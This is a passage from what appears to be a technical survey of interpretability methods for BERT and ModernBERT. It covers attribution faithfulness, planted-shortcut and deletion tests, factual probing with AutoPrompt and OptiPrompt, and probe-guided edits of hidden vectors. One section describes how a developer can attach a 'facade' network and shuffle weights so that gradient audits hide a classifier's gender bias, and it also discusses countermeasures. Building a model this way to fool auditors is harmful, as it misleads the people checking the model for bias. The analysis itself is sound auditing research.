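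Researchers call a word-importance score faithful if it describes the model accurately and plausible if it agrees with what people would choose. The two properties need separate evidence. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers of film reviews made little use of the rest of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A score that highlights the rating is faithful to such a classifier, even if a reader would have highlighted the criticism.

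Testing faithfulness against human judgements therefore penalises some correct scores. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf in a picture of a cabbage butterfly. A test that accepted only the area people had marked as the butterfly would score this as a mistake, but the network may have used the leaf.

### Changing the path

The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP* warns that the choice of baseline substantially affects the scores and that finding a good baseline often takes extensive experimentation. The path from the baseline to the input also affects the scores, and several variants for language models are designed to keep this path closer to real words.

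*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight-line path of ordinary integrated gradients with one whose points lie near word embeddings. It reports better results than ordinary integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) starts with evenly spaced points on the straight line, finds words near each point, and uses those words to bend the path.

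Keeping each vector near a word answers only part of the objection, because a sequence of such vectors may still not resemble a sensible sentence. The jumps between words can also be long, and the gradient may change a lot during a jump, so averaging it over a few points can approximate the integral poorly.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time and keeps the others at their true values. It suggests the mask token as the baseline because BERT saw masked sentences in training. The sum property has a surprising consequence here. When only word i moves, the scores of its vector's entries must add up to

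F(text) − F(text with word i masked)

Running the model once on the masked text gives the same total without any gradients. A 40-word text then needs 40 extra forward passes instead of at least 800 gradients at 20 points per word. With enough points, the sequential method's word score therefore matches the result of a masking test. It shows whether the output would change without the word and, like deletion, can give zero to each of two redundant words.

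### Planted shortcuts

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows in advance which words a trained model relies on. Bastings and colleagues therefore taught classifiers a rule they had chosen themselves. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into some of the training texts, and set those texts' labels according to the rule. A good attribution score should then be highest for the planted tokens.

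Three rules determined the labels. In the single-token rule, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In the token-in-context rule, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and whichever comes first determines the label. The texts were film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

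Two checks confirmed that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts with planted tokens, the BERT classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

The table shows how well each score identified the planted tokens in BERT. For a one-token rule, it gives the share of texts in which the planted token ranked first. For a two-token rule, it gives the average share of the planted tokens that ranked in the top two. Each cell lists the results for the single-token, token-in-context and ordered-pair rules, in that order. LIME, which needs no gradient, replaces random groups of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the output.

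| Score | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's entries | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
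| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |

The gradient norm, the simplest score, did best by a wide margin, and it needs only one backward pass, compared with 3,000 runs for LIME. It did less well on an LSTM classifier, where it found only about half of the planted tokens under the two-token rules for SST-2, while gradient times input found 76% and 92%. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

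Layer normalisation probably explains why several of the other scores failed on BERT. It makes the entries of the gradient sum to zero, so their mean is zero apart from rounding errors. These errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, but they can have either sign, so they would put an important token near the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. This roughly fits the results of 0.38 to 0.45.

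The same explanation accounts for the identical rows for gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the program scales the whole sum of word, position and segment vectors, normalisation cancels the scaling, and the output stays the same along almost the entire path. The gradient at a fraction α of the way is then the gradient at the actual input divided by α. Averaging over 100 points multiplies every token's gradient-times-input score by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2. With 1,000 points the factor is about 7.5. Because the factor is the same for every token, adding points can't improve the ranking.

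Checking the sum property would have exposed the problem. The computed scores don't add up to F(e) − F(b), because nearly all of the change in output happens when the vectors are extremely short, before the first of the 1,000 points.

These results are limited because Bastings and colleagues trained each classifier only once and tested only rules that depended on particular tokens. The new tokens could also have had unusually short vectors, which would have lengthened their gradients regardless of their importance. The training data for the two-token rules include texts in which a planted token appears but doesn't determine the label. If the gradient norm ranked the token much lower in texts like these, that would rule out short vectors as the explanation.

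### Deletion tests

A planted rule is artificial, so many researchers test scores on ordinary classifiers by deleting the highest-scoring words. If the scores are faithful, the probability of the predicted label should fall quickly as those words are removed. Deleting the lowest-scoring words first should have little effect.

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, ran both versions on BERT. They deleted 10% to 90% of each text's tokens and summarised the average fall in probability across these amounts. The table gives results for three of the 12 methods they compared. Raw attention uses the last layer's attention weights, and AttCAT combines attention with the vectors and gradients inside the network.

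| Method | SST-2, highest first | SST-2, lowest first | IMDB, highest first | IMDB, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.335 | 0.158 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.644 | 0.119 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.738 | 0.047 |

Contrast-CAT, the method the paper proposes, takes gradients with respect to the vectors in every layer. It multiplies these gradients by the difference between the text's vectors and those of a reference text for which the classifier gives the same label a very low probability. It then weights the results by attention. The experiment didn't include any score based on the input-embedding gradient, so it doesn't test whether the gradient norm, which succeeded with planted tokens, also works on ordinary text.

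Contrast-CAT also has an advantage in this test. For each text, it computes 30 sets of scores from different references, runs a deletion test on each, and averages only the ones that cause the largest falls in probability. So it selects scores partly by the measure that Han and colleagues then use to evaluate it. The result is useful for finding words whose deletion changes the prediction. But it is weaker evidence that contrasting vectors makes a score more faithful, because another method might also improve if it could test 30 candidates and keep the best ones.

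A more general objection is that deletion creates unnatural text. Removing "slow" from "It is very slow." leaves "It is very." The probability of "negative" might fall because the evidence is gone, or because the classifier rarely saw broken sentences in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised the same objection to altering images. They turned to mathematical criteria because they found no experiment that could separate the effects of unnatural inputs from faults in the model or the attribution method.

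Deleting the lowest-scoring words first also breaks the text, but on IMDB, with words ranked by Contrast-CAT, it lowered the probability by only 0.047 on average. Broken grammar alone therefore can't explain the fall of 0.738 when the highest-scoring words are deleted first. It could still explain some of the smaller differences between methods, since one method may leave more readable fragments than another. Replacing words with suitable alternatives would avoid most of the damage, but the result would then depend on the replacements.

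### Position and word preferences in BERT and ModernBERT

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) assigned two labels to inputs at random, so that a classifier could learn nothing from the data. Each input had 20 tokens in random order. One dataset used only "table", "the" and full stops, a second used full stops and commas, and a third used a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. For each dataset, they trained BERT and ModernBERT on 8,000 inputs, with ten random seeds each, and the classifiers performed at about chance level.

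They then recorded which token ranked highest under six methods: the gradient alone, integrated gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, and two methods that alter the input, LIME and Partition SHAP. With no bias, the top token should be equally likely to appear at any of the 20 positions, and no word should rank highest more than its share of the time. Kamp and colleagues measured how far the results differed from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for no bias and 1 for the largest possible difference between two distributions.

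Each cell of the table gives the distance for BERT, then for ModernBERT.

| Preference | "table", "the", full stop | Full stop, comma | Different punctuation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, average of six methods | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.06 |
| Position, gradient alone | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 |
| Word, average of six methods | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
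| Word, gradient alone | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |

ModernBERT had a weaker position preference than BERT in 13 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, but a stronger word preference in 15. BERT's position preference was mostly for tokens near the end. On full stops and commas, ModernBERT's gradient strongly favoured the first token. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

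Layer normalisation may account for part of this pattern, because it gives shorter vectors longer gradients. This would favour particular words wherever they appear in ModernBERT, and can also favour particular positions in BERT, whose vectors include position. The results for the gradient alone fit this explanation in two of the three datasets. The exception is ModernBERT's bias towards the first token among full stops and commas, which must have another cause.

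Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias probably comes from the attribution methods and not from the models, but the experiment doesn't fully establish this. A classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may really be more sensitive to the first token. Different methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Replacing the token at each position and measuring how much the output changes would be a more direct check.

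They also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the same method scored highest on both measures of position bias. But some of this agreement is expected, because if most methods have little bias, a strongly biased one will be far from both the unbiased distribution and the other methods.

Two standard deletion measures failed to detect the gradient's bias toward certain tokens. One measures how far the probability falls when only the top-ranked token is kept, and the other how far it falls when only that token is removed. For the different punctuation marks, both were close to zero for every method, because the classifiers had learned nothing and their probabilities hardly changed whatever was deleted. A ranking always has a top token, even when no token has much effect, so analysts should look at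 the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

The biases were much smaller on a task the models had learned. Kamp and colleagues trained both models to recognise statements of cause and effect, with F1 scores above 0.98. Each test input joined three sentences of the same class, and every set of three appeared in all six orders. Without position bias, the top token should fall in the first, second and third sentence equally often. BERT slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the distance was between 0.01 and 0.03 on texts without causal statements, and between 0.01 and 0.11 on texts with them.

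For BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients selected some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate". These scores are implausible, since a person wouldn't choose a comma as evidence of causation, but they may still be faithful, because the model might have used the comma.

### Models built to mislead an auditor

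A developer who wants to hide what a model depends on can manipulate its gradients. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) did this by combining an ordinary BERT classifier with a small second network, called a facade. They trained the facade to give every label the same probability but to have large gradients at chosen tokens, such as the first word or common words like "the". Adding the facade's raw scores to the classifier's barely changes the predictions, but the facade dominates the combined model's gradient.

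Wang and colleagues joined the two networks layer by layer into one larger network, with weights arranged so that neither part affected the other until the final sum. Someone could then hide this structure by shuffling the rows and columns of the weight matrices. The combined model agreed with the original on 99% of sentiment predictions and 98% of predictions about whether one sentence implies another. On question answering, however, the facade that targeted common words lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 77.0% to 73.4%.

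The table shows how often the first word got the highest score in the sentiment task. The gradient score is the absolute value of gradient times input, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. For the last column, Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, so that the facade's gradients would stand out more.

| Score | Original model | With facade | With facade and smaller original gradients |
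|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 7.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the resistance of integrated gradients to implementation invariance, which means that two models with the same outputs for all inputs get the same scores. But ordinary gradients also have this property, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, and the combined model's outputs are only nearly the same as the original model's. A tiny change in output can come with a large change in slope. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Integrated gradients use the average slope along a path, which changes by at most 0.001 between x = 0 and x = 1.

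With many tokens, the sum property of integrated gradients limits only the total of the scores, so a facade could still raise one token's score and lower another's by the same amount. The 47.8% in the last column shows that a developer can mislead integrated gradients at least some of the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data with few female surgeons or male physicians. In the original model, the average gradient score for gendered pronouns was 15% above that of an average token. With a facade trained on the sentiment task, it was 56% below average. Accuracy barely changed (95.5% compared with 95.9%), so the classifier could be just as biased as before while appearing much less so. The pronouns still scored well above average under integrated gradients.

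Inspecting the weights may not reveal the manipulation. Fine-tuning the model might remove it, but the auditor couldn't then tell whether the scores had changed because the manipulation was gone or because the model was different. The code is also worth checking, because Wang and colleagues' construction normalises the two parts of each vector separately, whereas standard BERT code normalises the whole vector. Running the weights in an unmodified library might therefore disrupt the manipulation.

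Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that are as different as possible. LIME isn't affected by misleading gradients, though other researchers have built models for which it gives misleading explanations. To test for a suspected gender bias, an auditor can change "she" to "he" throughout a biography, along with any other gendered words, and compare the predictions. This measures the effect on the prediction directly, keeps the text natural and doesn't require the model's weights. A facade that leaves the predictions almost unchanged can have little effect on the result.

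The drawback is that the auditor has to suspect the bias first. Gradient scores can suggest words that nobody thought to test, and they may do this well if the model's developer had no reason to disguise the bias. If the developer did have a reason, a low gradient score for a word isn't evidence that the model ignores that word.

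## Gradient-guided prompts and edited representations as probes

Attribution scores describe an existing text, but the input-embedding gradient can also guide a search for a new text that draws out what a model learned in training. The search works much like an attack, except that the goal is a correct answer instead of an error.

The usual test is LAMA, a 2019 benchmark. Its most widely used part has 34,039 facts in 41 relations, such as place of birth. Each relation has a hand-written prompt, such as "Dante was born in ____", and a model gets a fact right if its masked-word head ranks the correct token first. With these prompts, BERT gets 31.1% right. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that this kind of score is a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a different wording might draw out facts that the original prompt misses. They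 raised the score to 39.6% by finding other wordings and combining the model's answers to them.

### AutoPrompt

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the gradient to choose the words of a prompt. Each prompt for a relation consists of the subject, five or seven trigger tokens and a blank. Like universal triggers, the trigger tokens are the same for every subject.

All the triggers start as mask tokens. At each step, the program takes a batch of training facts and computes the gradient of the right answer's log-probability with respect to the input embedding at one trigger position. It then uses the swap estimate to rank every token in the vocabulary. It runs the model with each of the top-ranked tokens on a second batch of facts and keeps the prompt that gives the right answers the highest probability. Finally, the program uses a third set of facts to choose which prompt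 from the whole search to return.

The search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, none from the LAMA test. Shin and colleagues barred prompts from using proper nouns or any token that was an answer in the training facts, so that a prompt couldn't contain a common answer.

BERT's score rose to 42.9% with five trigger tokens and 43.3% with seven, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompts from the earlier work. The generated prompts make little sense. For example, the prompt for the kind of music Hall Overton played was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ____".

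The method can also turn the masked-word head into a classifier by adding up the probabilities of several tokens for each label. On SST-2, without any change to its weights, BERT classified 82.3% of film-review sentences correctly with an AutoPrompt prompt and 63.2% with a hand-written one. On two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and implications, the prompts did little better than chance. Shin and colleagues don't conclude that BERT lacks these abilities, because the search may have missed a prompt that works.

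They conclude that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested, but this follows only if the prompts add no knowledge of their own.

### OptiPrompt

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that the triggers be real tokens. Their method, OptiPrompt, places free vectors v₁ to v₅ between the subject and the blank, keeps the model's weights fixed, and uses gradient descent to minimise

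loss = −(average of log p(right answer | subject, v₁, …, v₅))

over 800 training facts per relation. This is free optimisation of input vectors, as in the "bark" experiment, but one set of vectors has to work for every subject. Nobody needs to read the prompt, so there is no back-projection.

OptiPrompt scored 47.6% on LAMA, or 48.6% when its prompt vectors started as the embeddings of the words in the hand-written prompt. AutoPrompt's published prompts scored 42.2% on the same test.

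Capital cities were an exception. Accuracy on these facts was 68.0% with the hand-written prompts and fell to 59.6% after OptiPrompt optimized them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that good prompts for this relation are rare and hard to find, but overfitting to the training facts seems more likely, because the search started from a good prompt and moved away from it.

### Does the prompt recall a fact or supply it?

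A relation as a whole can have regularities, even though the training and test facts don't overlap and learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested two methods that don't involve a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts is right 17.3% of the time. A simple classifier that also uses the words in the subject's name is right 24.6% of the time. It learns, for example, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

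They repeated the search on a network with BERT's design but random weights to find out whether prompts learn such regularities. This network has learned nothing from text, so any success must come from the training facts. The table gives the share of correct answers on a slightly smaller version of the test. Fine-tuning, in the last row, adjusts all the network's weights.

| Method | Trained BERT | Random weights |
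|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8% | 19.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 51.9% | 19.8% |

OptiPrompt can get correct answers for a fifth of the facts from a network that contains none of them. Almost all of these correct answers come from making the network give the most common answer for the relation.

AutoPrompt's score of zero on a random network doesn't show that its prompts are free of this problem, because such a network may give a token search too little to work with. With AutoPrompt's prompts for six relations, the trained BERT gave the most common answer in the training data more than 95% of the time. For one of these relations, the position an athlete plays, the hand-written prompt got 0.5% of the facts right, while AutoPrompt's "played colors skier ↔ defensive" got 41.7%. Zhong and colleagues' detailed results imply that AutoPrompt's prompt was right about every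 midfielder and nobody else, so the gain of 41 points is no evidence that BERT has learned any player's position.

Five tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 can carry about 74 bits of information, far too little to store hundreds of separate facts. But naming one common answer takes only about 15 bits, and barring that answer from the prompt doesn't help much if other words can suggest it.

Zhong and colleagues split the test facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if the simple classifier predicts it, or if a BERT with random weights or random token embeddings predicts it after fine-tuning. The remaining facts, about two-thirds of the total, are hard. Subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% wouldn't give the share of facts that BERT recalls, because BERT may also know some of the easy facts, and a prompt may exploit regularities better in a trained network than in a random one.

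| Prompt | Hard facts | Easy facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 25.6% | 47.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement may come from the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that hand-written prompts underestimate BERT, though a hard fact could still follow from a pattern that all three models missed.

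Shin and colleagues gave BERT a sentence stating each fact along with the prompt, and it gave the right answer 90.7% of the time. When they replaced the answer in the sentence with a random one and searched for new prompts, BERT gave the replacement only 56.4% of the time. They infer that much of the original accuracy came from facts BERT had already learned. But random replacements also remove the regularities in the answers, which could explain some of the drop.

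A correct answer to an optimised prompt shows that the model and the prompt together can produce the fact. Hand-written prompts are not fitted to training facts, but the model may still guess, for example by assuming that anyone with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether optimised prompts score better because they leak new knowledge into the model. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that recall, shortcuts and guesswork activate different mechanisms inside a model. If so, examining the model's internal vectors might distinguish these cases even when the answers are the same.

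### Wording and confidence in ModernBERT

A small change in a prompt's wording can have a large effect on BERT's predictions. Zhong and colleagues found that adding "a" before the blank in "has the position of ____" raised the share of people classified as bishops from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested whether the confidence of models including ModernBERT reflects such uncertainty. They used prompts without gradient search. For each of 7,731 facts, they wrote one full statement per possible answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Iran", had the model score every statement, and converted the scores into confidences with a softmax.

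The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For the last column, each fact was asked about in five wordings, and only the confidence behind the chosen answer was counted. If three wordings gave that answer with a confidence of 0.9 each, the combined confidence would be 3 × 0.9 / 5 = 0.54.

| Model | One wording | Five wordings |
|---|---|---|
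| BERT, smaller | 0.454 | 0.218 |
| ModernBERT, smaller | 0.462 | 0.143 |
| BERT, larger | 0.452 | 0.198 |
| ModernBERT, larger | 0.400 | 0.116 |

With one wording, ModernBERT is about as overconfident as BERT, and its advantage appears mainly with several wordings. A high probability for one filled-in blank is therefore weak evidence that either encoder has learned the fact. OPT-125m, a decoder similar in size to the smaller models, had an error of 0.299.

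### Editing hidden vectors

The other kind of probe, a small classifier trained on a model's vectors, can show what information each layer holds. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used probes to trace sentence structure through BERT and found that short phrases form in the lower layers and larger structures in the higher ones. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), which probes BERT-family models for an Italian construction, emphasises that the classifier must be weak, because a powerful one might work out the answer by itself.

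A successful probe of this kind shows that the information is available at that layer, but the model may never use it. Gradient-based interventions are meant to test whether it does. An analyst edits the vectors until the probe's prediction changes, feeds the edited vectors into the remaining layers, and checks whether the model's output changes too.

The gradient here is usually that of the probe's loss with respect to vectors in a hidden layer, rather than the input embeddings, and it passes back only through the probe. By that layer, the vector at each position contains information from the rest of the sentence, so editing it differs from replacing the token at that position.

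Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, applied this method to ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ____ falling." If only the dog was falling, the missing word is "was". If the woman saw both of them falling, it is "were". Their most successful probe was a three-layer network that predicted how far apart any two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. With z′ for the edited vectors, f for the probe and p for the tree they wanted, the program repeated the step

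z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), p)

where η sets the step size, until the probe's loss stopped improving.

Editing towards the "were" reading made BERT more likely to predict plural verbs, and the increase was significant in layers including 6 to 14. From layer 4 to layer 21 of this 24-layer model, the "were" edits raised the probability of plural verbs more than the "was" edits did. A second set of sentences gave similar results. General damage to the vectors wouldn't easily explain the edits' different effects, so this is fairly good evidence that BERT uses something close to what the probe detects. BERT could still be using a related property, such as whether the subject is plural.

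Edits guided by a probe that predicted each word's depth in the syntax tree had no consistent effect, although the probe predicted depth well. The edits also had little effect on a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions, even though the probes could recover sentence structure from its vectors. Tucker and colleagues suggest that this model may not use the structure. But a null result is hard to interpret, because the model might also store the same information in another form that the edit did not change.

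### How reliable the edits are

An edit can fail by leaving some of the target property in place or by changing other properties. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both failures in BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* Their test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys ____ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The edits changed the subject's number (singular or plural) in the vector at the blank and were meant to leave the number of "keys" alone.

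Separate probes, trained on other sentences, checked the results. Completeness, C, is 1 if the checking probe is certain of the intended new value. Selectivity, S, is 1 if its prediction for "keys" doesn't change. Reliability combines them:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

The table shows last-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting. FGSM takes one step in the direction of the gradient's signs, PGD takes 40 smaller steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. AlterRep moves the vector across the boundaries of a set of linear classifiers. INLP and RLACE try to erase the property instead of reversing it.

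| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three gradient methods changed the subject's number fairly well but also disturbed the information about "keys". They were still the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and FGSM and PGD in layer 4 had the best overall scores. AlterRep did best in the last three layers, but no method was reliable in every layer.

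*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that when an edit has low selectivity, the output may change because of the target property or because of collateral damage. In Canby and colleagues' test, the gradient methods could reduce BERT's accuracy as much as AlterRep did, but only with larger edits than those at their most reliable setting. An analyst looking only at accuracy might mistake this damage for evidence that BERT uses the property.

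Edited vectors, like the optimised vectors that never reached "neigh", may also not match any possible sentence. A singular subject can be made plural, but no English sentence corresponds to a subject whose number has been erased. Canby and colleagues think this may explain the low scores of INLP and RLACE. The probes used to check the edits were trained only on unedited vectors, so their results for all the edits are somewhat uncertain.

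Their test of BERT's behaviour edited only the last layer's vector, which goes straight to the masked-word head. The head uses that vector to choose between "lock" and "locks", so it is unsurprising that changing the grammatical number encoded there changes the verb. The result provides little evidence about how the earlier layers identify the subject.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) takes the gradient from the language model's own output head instead of from a trained probe, which removes the risk of following a probe's mistakes. But an edit that follows this gradient should change the output whether or not the model represents the property separately, so evidence about how the model represents the property has to come from the edit's other effects.
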